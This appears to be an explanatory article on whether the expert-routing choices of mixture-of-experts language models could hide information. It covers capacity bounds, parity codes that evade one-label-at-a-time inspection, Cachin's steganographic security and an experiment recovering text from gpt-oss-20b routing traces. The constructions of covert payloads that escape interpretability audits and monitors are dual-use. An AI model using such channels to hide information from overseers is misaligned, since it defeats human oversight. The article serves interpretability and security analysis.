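# Hidden information in the expert choices of mixture-of-experts models

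## Expert routing and what it means to hide information in it

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, in some or all of its layers and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. In a language model, each piece is a token, which is a word or part of one. A small function in each such layer, called the router, scores the experts for each token to decide which ones run. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the idea back about three decades, and its present form to a translation model that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017. The design is attractive because developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, one of the open models listed in *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 671 billion parameters and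 uses 37 billion of them on each token.

The routing trace lists the few experts that ran for each token at each layer. People can often give a single expert a readable description, such as "punctuation". Whether such descriptions capture all the information in the trace depends on how the layer works.

### One layer, step by step

gpt-oss-20b is a convenient example, since anyone can download its weights and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its dimensions. It has 24 layers, with 32 experts in each. Between layers the model keeps a vector of 2,880 numbers for each token. This is the residual stream, the running vector that all layers read and write. In each layer an attention block first adds in material from earlier tokens. The mixture-of-experts block then does the following for each token:

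1. It rescales the vector to a standard size and passes it to the router.
2. The router multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, which gives 32 scores, one per expert.
3. The block keeps the four highest scores and skips the other 28 experts.
4. A softmax function turns the four scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08.
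5. Each of the four experts computes an output vector, and the block adds these up in proportion to the weights.
6. The block adds the result to the residual stream.

Leaving the rescaling aside, and writing x for the token's vector, T for the set of selected experts, gᵢ for the weight of expert i and Eᵢ(x) for its output, the new vector is

x + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in T.

The details vary between models. In the version Fedus and colleagues describe, the softmax runs over all the experts before the selection, so the weights also depend a little on experts that never ran. Still, *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) calls top-k selection the de facto strategy in modern language models.

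Nobody assigns the experts their subjects. The router is trained together with the rest of the network, and without correction it tends to choose a few experts more often than the others. Those experts then train faster and receive even more tokens. Developers therefore often add a penalty for uneven use, as Pan and colleagues explain.

The routing just described is token-choice routing, in which each token takes its k highest-scoring experts and later tokens don't affect the choice. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents expert-choice routing as the inverse, with each expert taking its highest-scoring tokens from a pool. This evens out the load across experts, but *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) points out that it can leak information from future tokens.

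### Why a choice looks easier to read than a vector

A vector of 2,880 real numbers is hard to interpret because its individual numbers may not mean anything, and researchers must first find the directions that do. A choice among 32 experts looks far more manageable. A researcher can collect all the tokens that went to expert 17, look for what they have in common and record that as the expert's label. Pan and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models lend themselves to interpretability work because an identifiable, discrete subset of the weights processes each input. In their examples, some experts specialise in punctuation and others in proper nouns.

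*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) is otherwise favourable to the approach but describes two limitations. The activity inside each expert is still dense, so one internal unit may respond to several unrelated things. Training optimises the router only for performance, so its values may not reflect any property a person would recognise.

Most labels will also be broad, because the thirty-two experts in a layer have to cover everything the model processes. Two experts may well get the same label, so even an accurate label can fail to explain why a particular comma went to one "punctuation" expert and not to another.

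### Measuring what a choice tells

Information theory gives a way to say how much is left open. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only about 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict. Similarly, a router that sent every token to the same expert would have an entropy of zero, no matter how many experts the model had. A penalty on uneven use of the experts pushes the entropy up.

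Mutual information measures how much information one variable gives about another. Wang and Moulin write it in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X minus what remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result correctly nine times in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty about the result from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

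When two fair coins are tossed separately, seeing only one of them gives no information about whether they match, since a match is equally likely after heads or tails. Each coin's mutual information with the answer is therefore zero, and so is the sum, but the two coins together determine the answer and carry one full bit about it.

Routing could hide information in a combination of expert choices even if no single choice reveals it. Suppose layer 5 has two punctuation experts, A and B, and layer 6 has two more, C and D. In French text, commas go through A and C or through B and D, equally often. In English text, they go through A and D or through B and C, equally often. The label "punctuation expert" is accurate for all four. Each expert gets half the commas in either language, so neither choice alone reveals the language, but the pair always does. A researcher could find this pattern by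 tabulating the pairs for two layers, but could not tabulate every combination for 24 layers with four experts at each and a few hundred tokens.

The question is whether, when every choice has a true label, the combination of choices can still carry a hidden payload, meaning information about some variable that the labels, read one by one, do not reveal. The invented example shows that this is possible, but it is not evidence that training ever produces it. No published study appears to show an ordinary token-choice language model hiding a message in its routes.

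### Covert channels and steganography

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program does not pass the data to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, while a second program watches the machine speed up and slow down. Lampson named paths of this last type covert channels, meaning those "not intended for information transfer at all". (Later usage widened the term to take in shared storage as well.)

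A route's purpose is to decide which weights process a token, and anything else it conveys travels much as data did through the machine load in Lampson's example. Two of his observations therefore apply to routing. First, a suitable code can send data reliably, if slowly, through even a slight and noisy effect on the machine, as long as the effect is not zero. Second, closing a covert channel completely may be expensive, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage can bound the channel's capacity instead.

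Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking carrier. According to Wang and Moulin, steganography must keep the existence of a message secret, while cryptography must keep its content secret. The usual illustration is Gustavus Simmons's 1984 prisoners' problem, in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) formalises this arrangement as three procedures: generating a shared key, embedding the message and extracting it.

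Each of the story's four parts has a counterpart in a routed network. The writer is the router and the layers that feed it, which together shape the choices. The carrier is the pattern of choices. The reader is whatever decodes the pattern, which may be later layers, another module or an outsider who has obtained the trace. The observer, like the warden, sees the same pattern but reads it one label at a time. A training process that rewards useful codes could produce one without any intent on the writer's part.

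An observer of this kind can mainly check whether each expert appears about as often as it should. Wang and Moulin analyse a writer who faces this test, where only the frequencies of single symbols have to look normal, and compare it with the strictest possible test, where the altered carrier must have exactly the same distribution as an untouched one. For carriers made of independent draws from one distribution, the writer can hide as much information under the strict test as under the weak one. Their construction requires the writer and reader to share a secret shuffling of the symbols, which serves as a key. The theorem does not directly apply to routing, because router choices are not independent draws and there is no reason to think that a router and its readers share a key. It does show that checking a sequence more thoroughly can add little protection when the writer and reader share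 a key.

The classical definition is hard to apply to neural networks because it requires a sample of carriers known to hide nothing. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) make this objection about a language model's written reasoning in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. One would have to know which texts hide something before one could define a normal sample. The same problem arises with routes, because nobody has a reference router known to hide nothing.

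They instead compare what two agents can do with the same message. The receiver knows the code, while the sentinel is about equally capable but does not know it. If the message raises the receiver's accuracy on some task by 20 percentage points and the sentinel's by 5, the "steganographic gap" is 15 points. Any positive gap makes the message steganographic for that task and that pair of agents. This definition relies on a notion of usable information. Encrypting a text may remove none of its information, in the sense of mutual information, but it makes the text useless to anyone with limited means of decoding. Whether information is hidden therefore depends on who is trying to read it. A routing pattern may be opaque to a person with a list of expert labels but legible to a decoder trained on millions of traces.

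### When the route matters as a channel

In an ordinary language model, there is a strong reason to doubt that the later layers need a code in the routes. The token's whole vector, the x at the start of the layer's formula, bypasses the experts and goes on to the next layer with their output added to it. That output also varies continuously, because two tokens that go to the same four experts can have quite different weights, and each expert's output depends on the vector it receives. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* describes the layer as one very wide network in which the router sets most of the hidden units to zero and scales the rest. The discrete choice determines only which units are zero, and the values of the other units carry the rest of the information.

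Under token-choice routing, the selection is also a fixed function of x, ignoring random noise in the router and the caps that some systems place on the number of tokens per expert. The choice therefore has zero entropy once x is known. A later layer could perhaps infer from the residual stream which experts had run, but this would add no information about the text beyond what x already contained. Since the network can already pass information through the residual stream's 2,880 numbers, it would gain little by encoding it in the choice of experts. This argument fails or is irrelevant in three situations.

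One arises when people treat the route as the explanation of what the model did. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) gives a recent example using a reward model (a model that scores answers by how well people would like them) with between 10 and 50 experts. To label an expert, the procedure collects the user prompts for which that expert received a high routing weight, then asks a language model to find the concrete property of the prompts that causes the high weight. Adding experts made the groups of prompts more coherent at first, but helped little beyond a certain number. The language model is asked about one expert at a time, so the labels would miss a property that shows only in which experts fire together. Because of the bypass, an explanation based on routes can also miss whatever went through the residual stream.

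The route can also be the only link between two modules. Since no information can then bypass it, training favors choices that encode whatever the receiving module needs. Standard mixture-of-experts layers never meet this condition. Fedus and colleagues describe a variant that comes somewhat closer, in which developers train each expert separately as a complete language model, but the chosen expert still receives the text itself as well as the routing decision. The strict case occurs in other kinds of network: classifiers that must pass everything through a list of yes-or-no concepts, image models that compress a picture into entries from a fixed codebook, and agents that can communicate only by sending each other symbols.

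Finally, the trace may leave the system. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and the hardware sends each token's vector to the processors that hold its experts, so the traffic between machines reflects the routes. When several parties run a model together, one of them may routinely see part of the trace. Others may infer it indirectly. In a small test model with two experts, *GATEBLEED* (2025) inferred which one had run from the processor's power-saving behaviour. An outsider who lacks the residual stream can learn from the routes even if they only repeat what the stream already holds. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder that recovers most of the words in short passages from the expert selections alone, and they advise operators to consider the selections as sensitive as the text.

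## How many bits a routing pattern can hold, and how many can be hidden

### The counting limit

Suppose a layer has n experts and selects k of them for each token. A routing trace records only which experts ran, so their order does not matter, and the number of possible selections is the binomial coefficient

C(n,k) = n! / (k! (n−k)!).

A choice among N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits, and it carries that much only when all N are equally likely. One layer can therefore carry at most log₂ C(n,k) bits per token. Bits from different layers and tokens add up in full only if the choices are independent of each other, so the most that a model with L routed layers could carry over T tokens is

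T × L × log₂ C(n,k) bits.

This is the counting limit. It applies to token-choice routing; for expert-choice routing one has to count assignments over the whole pool of tokens.

A small router that picks two of eight experts for each token has C(8,2) = 28 possible selections, or about 4.81 bits. A model with 24 such layers could carry at most about 115 bits per token, or 1.4 kilobytes over a hundred tokens.

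The routing patterns of large models can hold far more bits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, has 61 routed layers. Each layer selects 6 of 384 experts for each token, according to the model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). (One more expert runs on every token, so it adds no information to the trace.) Each layer therefore has about 4.3 trillion possible selections, or 41.96 bits, and the 61 layers together give 2,560 bits per token.

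This count is too high because the first three layers have no learned router. They assign experts by a fixed hash of the token's ID, so their choices can reveal only which token it was. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, for example, the three layers together could carry at most 17 bits per token, compared with 126 under the formula. The other 58 layers can carry at most 2,434 bits per token.

Some models also restrict which experts can run together. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 58 routed layers that each select 8 of 256 experts. The experts sit on eight nodes (groups of processors), 32 to a node, and a token may go to at most four nodes. Without this rule the limit would be 48.54 bits per layer. To count what the rule allows, start with the 70 ways to pick four nodes and the C(128,8) selections available on each set of four. This counts any selection that fits on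 three nodes or fewer several times over. Correcting for that gives

70 C(128,8) − 224 C(96,8) + 280 C(64,8) − 160 C(32,8) ≈ 7.2 × 10¹³,

or 46.03 bits. The rule forbids more than four selections in five and still costs only 2.5 bits per layer, since the limit grows with the logarithm of the count. Over 58 layers it lowers the total from about 2,815 to 2,670 bits per token. DeepSeek dropped the rule in V4.

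The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the configurations of several other open models, which give the following limits.

| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Limit per layer, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 8 | 2 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 42.0 |
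| DeepSeek-V3, with the node rule | 256 | 8 | 46.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 53.3 |

The number of selected experts matters as much as the size of the pool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 50% more experts than DeepSeek-V3, but it has a lower limit on bits per layer because it runs six experts instead of eight.

### Why real routes carry less

The realised entropy of a routing pattern is the number of bits it carries, given how often each selection actually occurs. It is lower than the counting limit for several reasons.

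Some experts receive more tokens than others, which reduces the information each routing choice carries. If a layer sends each token to one of eight experts and uses them equally, each choice carries 3 bits. If one expert gets half the tokens and the other seven share the rest equally, each choice carries an average of 2.40 bits.

Layers also repeat each other. The chain rule of entropy splits the total into what each layer adds to the ones before it:

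H(E₁, …, E_L) = H(E₁) + H(E₂ | E₁) + H(E₃ | E₁, E₂) + …

where E₁ is the choice at layer 1, and so on. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which proposes a design that makes neighbouring layers route more alike, simplifies this by letting each layer depend only on the one directly before it. Each layer then adds H(E_l) − I(E_l; E_{l−1}), its own entropy minus the part that the previous layer already gave away. Suppose two layers have eight equally busy experts each, and in nine cases out of ten the choice at the first layer settles the choice at the second, with the remaining cases spread evenly over the other seven experts. The second layer then adds 0.75 bits instead of 3. For gpt-oss-20b, Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the separate entropies of the layers sum to 206 bits per token against a counting limit of 363, and that sum still ignores any overlap between layers.

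The routes of successive tokens are also partly redundant. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialisation, argues that because each word in a text is partly predictable from the last, a router that follows the text closely will produce equally predictable sequences of routes. The intuition is sound, but *DBES* formalises it with an incorrect inequality, in which the entropy of the routes is at most the maximum entropy minus the mutual information between text and routes. A deterministic router that used all its routes equally and independently would break this bound, because its routes would have the maximum entropy and their mutual information with the text would also equal that maximum.

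The entropy of the text sets a firmer ceiling. Under token-choice routing, and ignoring numerical noise, the text determines the whole trace, so the trace cannot have more entropy than the text. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b contains 201,088 tokens, which is 17.6 bits per token if all are equally likely. Over a long text, its trace therefore cannot average more than 17.6 bits per token, no matter how many layers the model has. Real text is predictable, so the true figure must be lower. Most of the 363 bits therefore cannot be used when only the text varies. A code could still use the surplus, because the model could route the same text in a vast number of different ways, and training might settle on any of them.

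### What load balancing changes

Su and Liu (2026), in *Variational Inference, Entropy, and Orthogonality*, work out why a penalty on uneven use raises the entropy of the individual choices. The usual penalty is proportional to

N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ the average probability that the router gives it. Su and Liu show that lowering the penalty amounts to raising a close relative of the entropy of expert use, which peaks when all experts are equally busy.

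Su and Liu describe the router as a communication channel from the token X to an expert Z, with I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X). Balancing the load across N experts raises H(Z) towards log N. Selecting only k experts caps H(Z|X), the uncertainty about the expert once the token is known, at log k. With perfect balance, the channel therefore carries at least log N − log k. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro this lower bound would be 6 bits per layer, far below the counting limit of 42 bits. The two numbers measure different things, because Su and Liu's Z is one expert drawn from the selected few, while the counting limit covers the whole selection.

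A router can balance its load perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the text, for example by ignoring the token and picking experts at random. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) uses this case as its zero point for information and proves that, at the same level of balance, more decisive routing carries more information about the token.

Balance among experts also doesn't guarantee variety among selections. A common measure of balance, which *MoRE* (2026) defines for one layer at a time, divides the entropy of the experts' shares of the load by its maximum, so a perfectly even load scores 1. If eight experts always run in the same four pairs, each pair equally often, every expert gets the same load and the layer scores 1. But only four selections are possible, so the layer carries 2 bits where the counting limit allows 4.81.

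Deylam Salehi (2026), in *Expert Routing for Communication-Efficient MoE via Finite Expert Banks*, measures how accuracy changes with the number of bits about the input that the routing conveys, using a small bank of pretrained image networks as the experts and handwritten digits as the input. Like Su and Liu, he measures how much information an expert's identity gives about the input. Calculating how much a pattern could hide also requires subtracting what the labels already reveal.

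### Two experts under one label

Suppose each layer has eight experts and sends every token to one of them. People have sorted the experts into four classes of two, such as two for punctuation and two for numbers. The two experts in a class compute the same thing, so the model's output is the same whichever one runs.

If the experts are used equally, the choice of expert carries 3 bits. The label accounts for 2 of them, since there are four classes, and the third is the choice between the twins, which no label records. Over 24 layers, that choice can hide 24 bits per token, or 300 bytes over a hundred tokens, while every label remains correct. Checking the model's output would not reveal these bits either, because the output does not depend on which twin ran.

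In general, if E is the chosen expert and C its label class, then

H(E) = H(C) + H(E | C).

The last term is the number of bits that the labels leave open, which depends on how finely people label as well as on the model. Someone who labelled all eight experts "general text" would leave all 3 bits open. If someone found a real difference between the twins, they could give them different labels and reduce the term to zero.

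If two experts run instead of one, the number of free bits depends on the token. Of the 28 possible selections, four are pairs of twins, which have no free bits. The other 24 combine experts from two different classes. There are six such pairs of classes, and the router can fill each pair in four ways, so these selections have 2 free bits. If all 28 selections are equally common, the average is 1.71 free bits per layer.

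Load balancing also affects how many bits the choice between twins can carry. If one twin handled 90% of the load of its class, the choice would carry only 0.47 bits, and 24 layers would offer about 11 bits per token. A penalty on uneven use pushes the twins towards equal shares, which brings the total back up to 24 bits per token. A code would use the assignment of tokens to twins, which the penalty does not affect.

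The example is invented, and its weakest point is the assumption that the twin experts are perfectly interchangeable. Researchers have measured how often a real model's output stays intact when the route changes, and exact interchangeability can't be taken for granted. The example also doesn't explain why a router would use the free bit for anything. A router that split commas between the twins according to a trivial quirk of the token's vector would fill the same 24 bits without conveying anything a reader wants.

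### A bit that no single choice reveals

A careful observer might go beyond the labels by numbering the twins 0 and 1 and testing whether either number correlates with some sensitive property of the text. This test catches the simplest codes but misses any code that spreads the property over two layers.

Let S be a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let A, the choice between twins at one layer, be a fair coin toss independent of S. The choice at the next layer is B = A ⊕ S, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, so B equals A if S is 0 and differs from A if S is 1. The four combinations of S and A are equally likely.

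| S | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the two rows with A = 0, S is 0 once and 1 once, and likewise for A = 1. A alone therefore gives no information about S, so I(A;S) = 0. The same is true of B, so I(B;S) = 0. But S always equals A ⊕ B, so A and B together determine it, and I(A,B;S) = 1 bit. The French and English commas described earlier followed this pattern, with the language as S.

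A deterministic router can't choose A at random, but it could use any feature of the text that is evenly split and unrelated to S, such as whether the previous word has an even number of letters.

Hiding secret bits this way from an observer who reads one choice at a time uses only one bit out of 24 in a model with 24 layers. The first layer shows a random bit A, and each of the other 23 shows A ⊕ Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is a different secret bit for each layer. Each choice on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret bits are, but all 24 together reveal the 23 secret bits.

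An observer who tabulated the choices in each pair of layers would break this code, and 24 layers make only 276 pairs. The writer could respond by using five coin tosses instead of one. Five layers would show the tosses, and each of the other 19 would show a secret bit combined by exclusive-or with a different set of two or more tosses. Because no two layers use the same set, any pair of choices looks random, and 19 bits per token remain hidden from every test of pairs. At the other extreme, the writer could hide a single secret bit as the exclusive-or of all 24 choices, so that any 23 of them reveal nothing about it.

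Inspecting experts one at a time can therefore reveal a hidden payload but cannot rule one out. Testing larger groups of experts helps against codes that use smaller groups, but the number of groups to test grows very quickly, especially if a code also spans multiple tokens. How likely training is to produce such a code is a separate question.

### Cachin's definition of a secure message

In these examples, "hidden" means that the labels, read singly, do not give the payload away. An observer might still notice that something is odd about the routes. Christian Cachin set a stricter standard, under which the observer cannot even tell whether there is a message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the observer's task as a statistical test between two explanations of what she sees. Either it is an innocent carrier, drawn from a distribution P_C, or it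 bears a message and comes from another distribution, P_M. The relative entropy measures how far apart they are:

D(P_C ‖ P_M) = Σ P_C(c) log₂ ( P_C(c) / P_M(c) ), summed over all possible carriers c.

The relative entropy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. In a perfectly secure system, the observer can do no better than guess.

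If each twin normally handles half the tokens of its class, and a sender uses the pair to carry a payload in which 60% of the bits are zeros, the relative entropy is about 0.03 bits per choice. For independent choices, Cachin shows that the observer's chance of missing the message, at a fixed rate of false alarms, shrinks exponentially as the total relative entropy grows. One token passing through 24 layers gives a total of about 0.7 bits, which is weak evidence. A hundred tokens give about 71 bits, and she will almost certainly notice. If the sender encrypts the payload first, so that zeros and ones become equally common, the relative entropy drops to zero and more data does not help her.

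Cachin gives a close parallel to the twins. Alice is allowed to send Bob a certain digital image, and she has a set of variants that nobody can tell apart by eye. She always sends a random member of the set, and when she has a message to hide, the message determines which one.

He also warns that the guarantee depends on the assumption about what innocent carriers look like. Encrypted text looks exactly like random bits, so under his definition it is a perfectly secure way to hide a message among random bits, but no prison warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. This is a serious gap for routes, because no innocent reference router exists to supply P_C.

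Under this definition, the payload cannot exceed the carriers' normal entropy. For any given key, different messages need different carriers, so the messages cannot have more entropy than the carriers, and perfect security requires the carriers to keep their normal distribution. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives this limit for Cachin's setting, and *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that a sender can approach it even when each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The construction uses the message to choose one carrier from a set of equally probable ones, and equally busy twins form such a set.

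The relevant figure for a routed model is the realised entropy of its expert choices, which can be many times smaller than the counting limit. If the payload must also leave every label unchanged, the figure falls further, to the entropy that remains once the labels are fixed.

Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *L2 · M = C2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, applied Cachin's approach to text written by language models. A model normally picks each token at random from a list of probabilities. Their method splits the list into two halves of nearly equal total probability, uses a message bit to choose one, and repeats this for as long as the halves come out nearly equal. One token can carry at most as many bits as the entropy of the list. In texts of 1,000 tokens, they could embed about 0.9 bits per token with Llama-7B and about 2.8 with GPT-2 (both small, older models) before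 their statistical test was likely to raise an alarm. Over about a million tokens with Llama, the test still found slight irregularities at 0.46 bits per token, so a safe rate depends on how much the observer sees.

### The objection from determinism

Gaure and colleagues could replace the random numbers that choose each token, but a token-choice router normally uses no randomness. Anyone with the weights and the text can run the model again and get the same routing trace, so the trace has zero entropy given both.

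Cachin's framework can express the objection exactly, because it compares the two distributions given outside information that everyone knows, such as the weather on the day the prisoners write. If that information includes the text and the weights, an untouched router has exactly one possible trace. Any departure from it exposes the sender, so no message can be hidden.

The objection succeeds against one kind of threat, in which somebody tampers with a running system and swaps twins to smuggle out data. An auditor who recomputes the routes will find the mismatches, but she has to allow for some accidental ones. Nuriyev and Kulp note that near-ties between experts, rounding in reduced-precision arithmetic and small irregularities in how graphics processors compute can occasionally flip a selection. A patient tamperer could make swaps only at near-ties, where a flip looks like an accident.

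If the router learned the code in training, however, the code is part of the weights, so recomputing the trace reproduces it. The auditor finds no mismatch and learns nothing new about what the pattern conveys. In the parity example, she would get the same A and B as before, and S would stay hidden unless she thought to combine them.

Here too, whether information is hidden depends on the observer. For someone who has the trace but not the text, the routes are uncertain and can carry up to their realised entropy. Someone who has the text and a list of labels could in principle work out everything the trace contains, but does not do so by reading the labels. The payload can therefore be any property of the text that this person has not computed, such as the model's estimate of the writer's age. Detection in Gaure and colleagues' test also depends on the observer, who is assumed to know the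 exact model and its settings. They consider this assumption very conservative and expect detection to become close to impossible for an observer who knows less.

### How noise reduces the payload

So far we have assumed that the reader receives every choice exactly as the router made it. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* points out that Cachin's definition does not model noise. This omission hardly matters within a single run, because later layers use the output of whichever experts ran, but it does matter for an outsider who infers the routes from power use or network traffic and sometimes gets them wrong.

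Suppose each choice between twins reaches the reader with a 5% chance of being flipped. The uncertainty that a flip adds is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time:

H(0.05) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

At a flip rate of 5%, each binary choice can carry 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, and the 24 free bits per token shrink to about 17. The loss is much larger than 5% because the reader does not know which choices are wrong. Capacity falls to 0.53 bits per choice at a flip rate of 10% and to zero at 50%. Reaching 0.71 bits also requires an error-correcting code spread over many choices. Without one, the router and reader would have to accept mistakes or repeat the message.

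Noise does more damage to payloads that are spread over several layers. In the parity example, the reader gets S wrong whenever exactly one of the two choices flips, which happens 9.5% of the time, so the pair carries 0.55 bits about S instead of 1. If a secret bit depends on all 24 choices, the reader gets it wrong 46% of the time, and one token's trace carries less than 0.005 bits about it. So the codes that best resist an observer who tests small groups of layers are also the first to fail when the reader's copy of the trace is imperfect.

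## Recovering text from the expert choices of gpt-oss-20b

The counting limit is the most information that a routing trace could carry. One way to find out what a trace does carry is to try to decode it, as Nuriyev and Kulp did for gpt-oss-20b. They trained networks to predict the tokens of a passage from its expert selections alone, and the best network got 91.2% of them right.

### The experiment

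Nuriyev and Kulp ran the model over 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, in passages of 32 tokens. The model only read the passages. For every token, they recorded which four of the 32 experts ran at each of the 24 layers, which makes 96 expert numbers per token. This record, or trace, leaves out the experts' scores, weights and order. They then trained decoders to recover the passages from their traces, and tested them on another 10 million tokens from the same collection.

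The trace records only which four experts the model selected at each layer. A layer has 35,960 possible selections and the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so a decoder has to combine layers to tell all the tokens apart. Nuriyev and Kulp cite an argument by Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) that a language model's internal vectors almost always determine the text exactly. The trace omits those vectors, so the argument did not guarantee that text could be recovered from expert choices.

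The simpler of the two decoders is a three-layer network that processes the trace of one token at a time. The other is a transformer that processes the traces of all 32 tokens together, so its prediction for each token can use the traces of both earlier and later tokens. It represents each layer's selection as a row of 32 digits, with ones for the four selected experts and zeros for the rest, and merges the 24 rows into one vector per token.

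| What the decoder sees | Right at the first guess | Right token in its top five | Right token in its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token's trace | 63.1% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| The traces of all 32 tokens | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

In a passage of 32 tokens, the single-token decoder makes about 12 mistakes on average and the transformer fewer than three.

### What the neighbouring tokens add

The transformer identifies 91.2% of tokens correctly, whereas the single-token decoder's ten best guesses include the right token only 84.3% of the time. The transformer therefore does more than choose better among those guesses. It apparently gets information from the neighbours' traces that the simpler decoder could not get from a token's own trace.

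Some of this recovery is possible because text is predictable. If the traces of the surrounding tokens reveal "the United ... of America", the missing word is easy to guess regardless of its own trace.

The rest may come from the model's attention, which carries information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. According to OpenAI, the attention blocks of gpt-oss alternate between covering the full text and covering a window of 128 tokens. Even that window is longer than these passages, so every layer can use all the earlier tokens. A token can therefore affect the routes of later tokens, whose traces then contain direct evidence of what it was. Attention also makes a single trace harder to interpret on its own, because a comma can take different routes in different sentences.

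Nuriyev and Kulp do not separate these effects. Running the experiment on randomly shuffled words would help, since shuffling destroys the predictability but leaves the attention in place. The decoders could also explain part of the gap, since a transformer is more powerful than three plain layers. But extra depth alone did not close the gap, as the single-token decoder got worse with more than six layers.

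In each case, an observer recovers less by reading one token's route through all 24 layers than by reading the routes of the whole passage together.

### How much uncertainty is left

An accuracy of 91.2% can be turned into a statement about bits with Fano's inequality. Let X be the true token, Y the trace, e the decoder's error rate and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(V − 1),

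where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

The reasoning can be illustrated with a proofreader who knows the text and corrects the decoder's guesses. For each token, she says whether the guess is right, which takes h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, she also names the right token among the V − 1 others, which takes at most log₂(V − 1) bits. The trace and her corrections together give the exact text, so the uncertainty left by the trace, in bits, is at most the average length of her corrections.

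For the transformer, e is 0.088, so

H(X|Y) ≤ 0.43 + 0.088 × 17.62 ≈ 1.98 bits.

On average, the trace of the passage leaves at most about 2 bits of uncertainty about each token, as much as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Nuriyev and Kulp do not calculate this limit, but it follows from the accuracy they report and the size of the vocabulary. The same formula gives about 7.5 bits for the single-token decoder.

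Both figures are higher than necessary because they are calculated as if all other tokens were equally likely after a wrong guess. The proofreader can instead use the decoder's ranking and say whether the right token is first, second to fifth, sixth to tenth, or lower. With the accuracies in the table, this lowers the bound to about 1.5 bits for the transformer and about 4.7 bits for the single-token decoder.

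### Bounds from below and from above

The information that the trace gives about the text is the entropy of the text minus the uncertainty that remains once the trace is known. Suppose, for illustration, that the entropy is 5 bits per token after accounting for the predictability of language, or 160 bits for a 32-token passage. Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty to 32 × 1.98 ≈ 63 bits, so the trace must give at least 97 bits of information about the passage.

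This is a lower bound because a decoder may be too small, or trained on too few examples, to recover all the information in the trace. Nuriyev and Kulp found that accuracy fell gradually when they trained on less data, and a better decoder might well beat 91.2%. Success on new text proves that the information is in the trace, because the decoder has no other input.

Summing entropies over layers, by contrast, overestimates the information in the expert choices. Nuriyev and Kulp obtained the 206 bits per token mentioned earlier by counting how often each selection occurred at each layer, computing the entropy from those counts, and adding up the results for the 24 layers. That is an average of 8.6 bits per layer, as much as a choice among about 380 equally common selections. The sum counts information shared by two layers twice, so it is an upper bound, as is the counting limit of 363 bits.

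Neither number accounts for repetition between tokens, which is large over a passage. Multiplying 206 by 32 gives about 6,600 bits, but a trace cannot have more entropy than the text that determines it, and the text of the invented passage has only 160 bits. The trace's true entropy would then lie between 97 and 160 bits, and more than 97% of the 6,600 bits would be repetition.

### How the layers overlap

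Nuriyev and Kulp also estimated how much information the expert choices at one layer give about those at another, for every pair of layers. The choices in the first seven layers share a lot of information with each other. Those in the middle layers, particularly around layer 11, share less with both the early and the late layers, which Nuriyev and Kulp interpret as a sign of distinct routing regimes.

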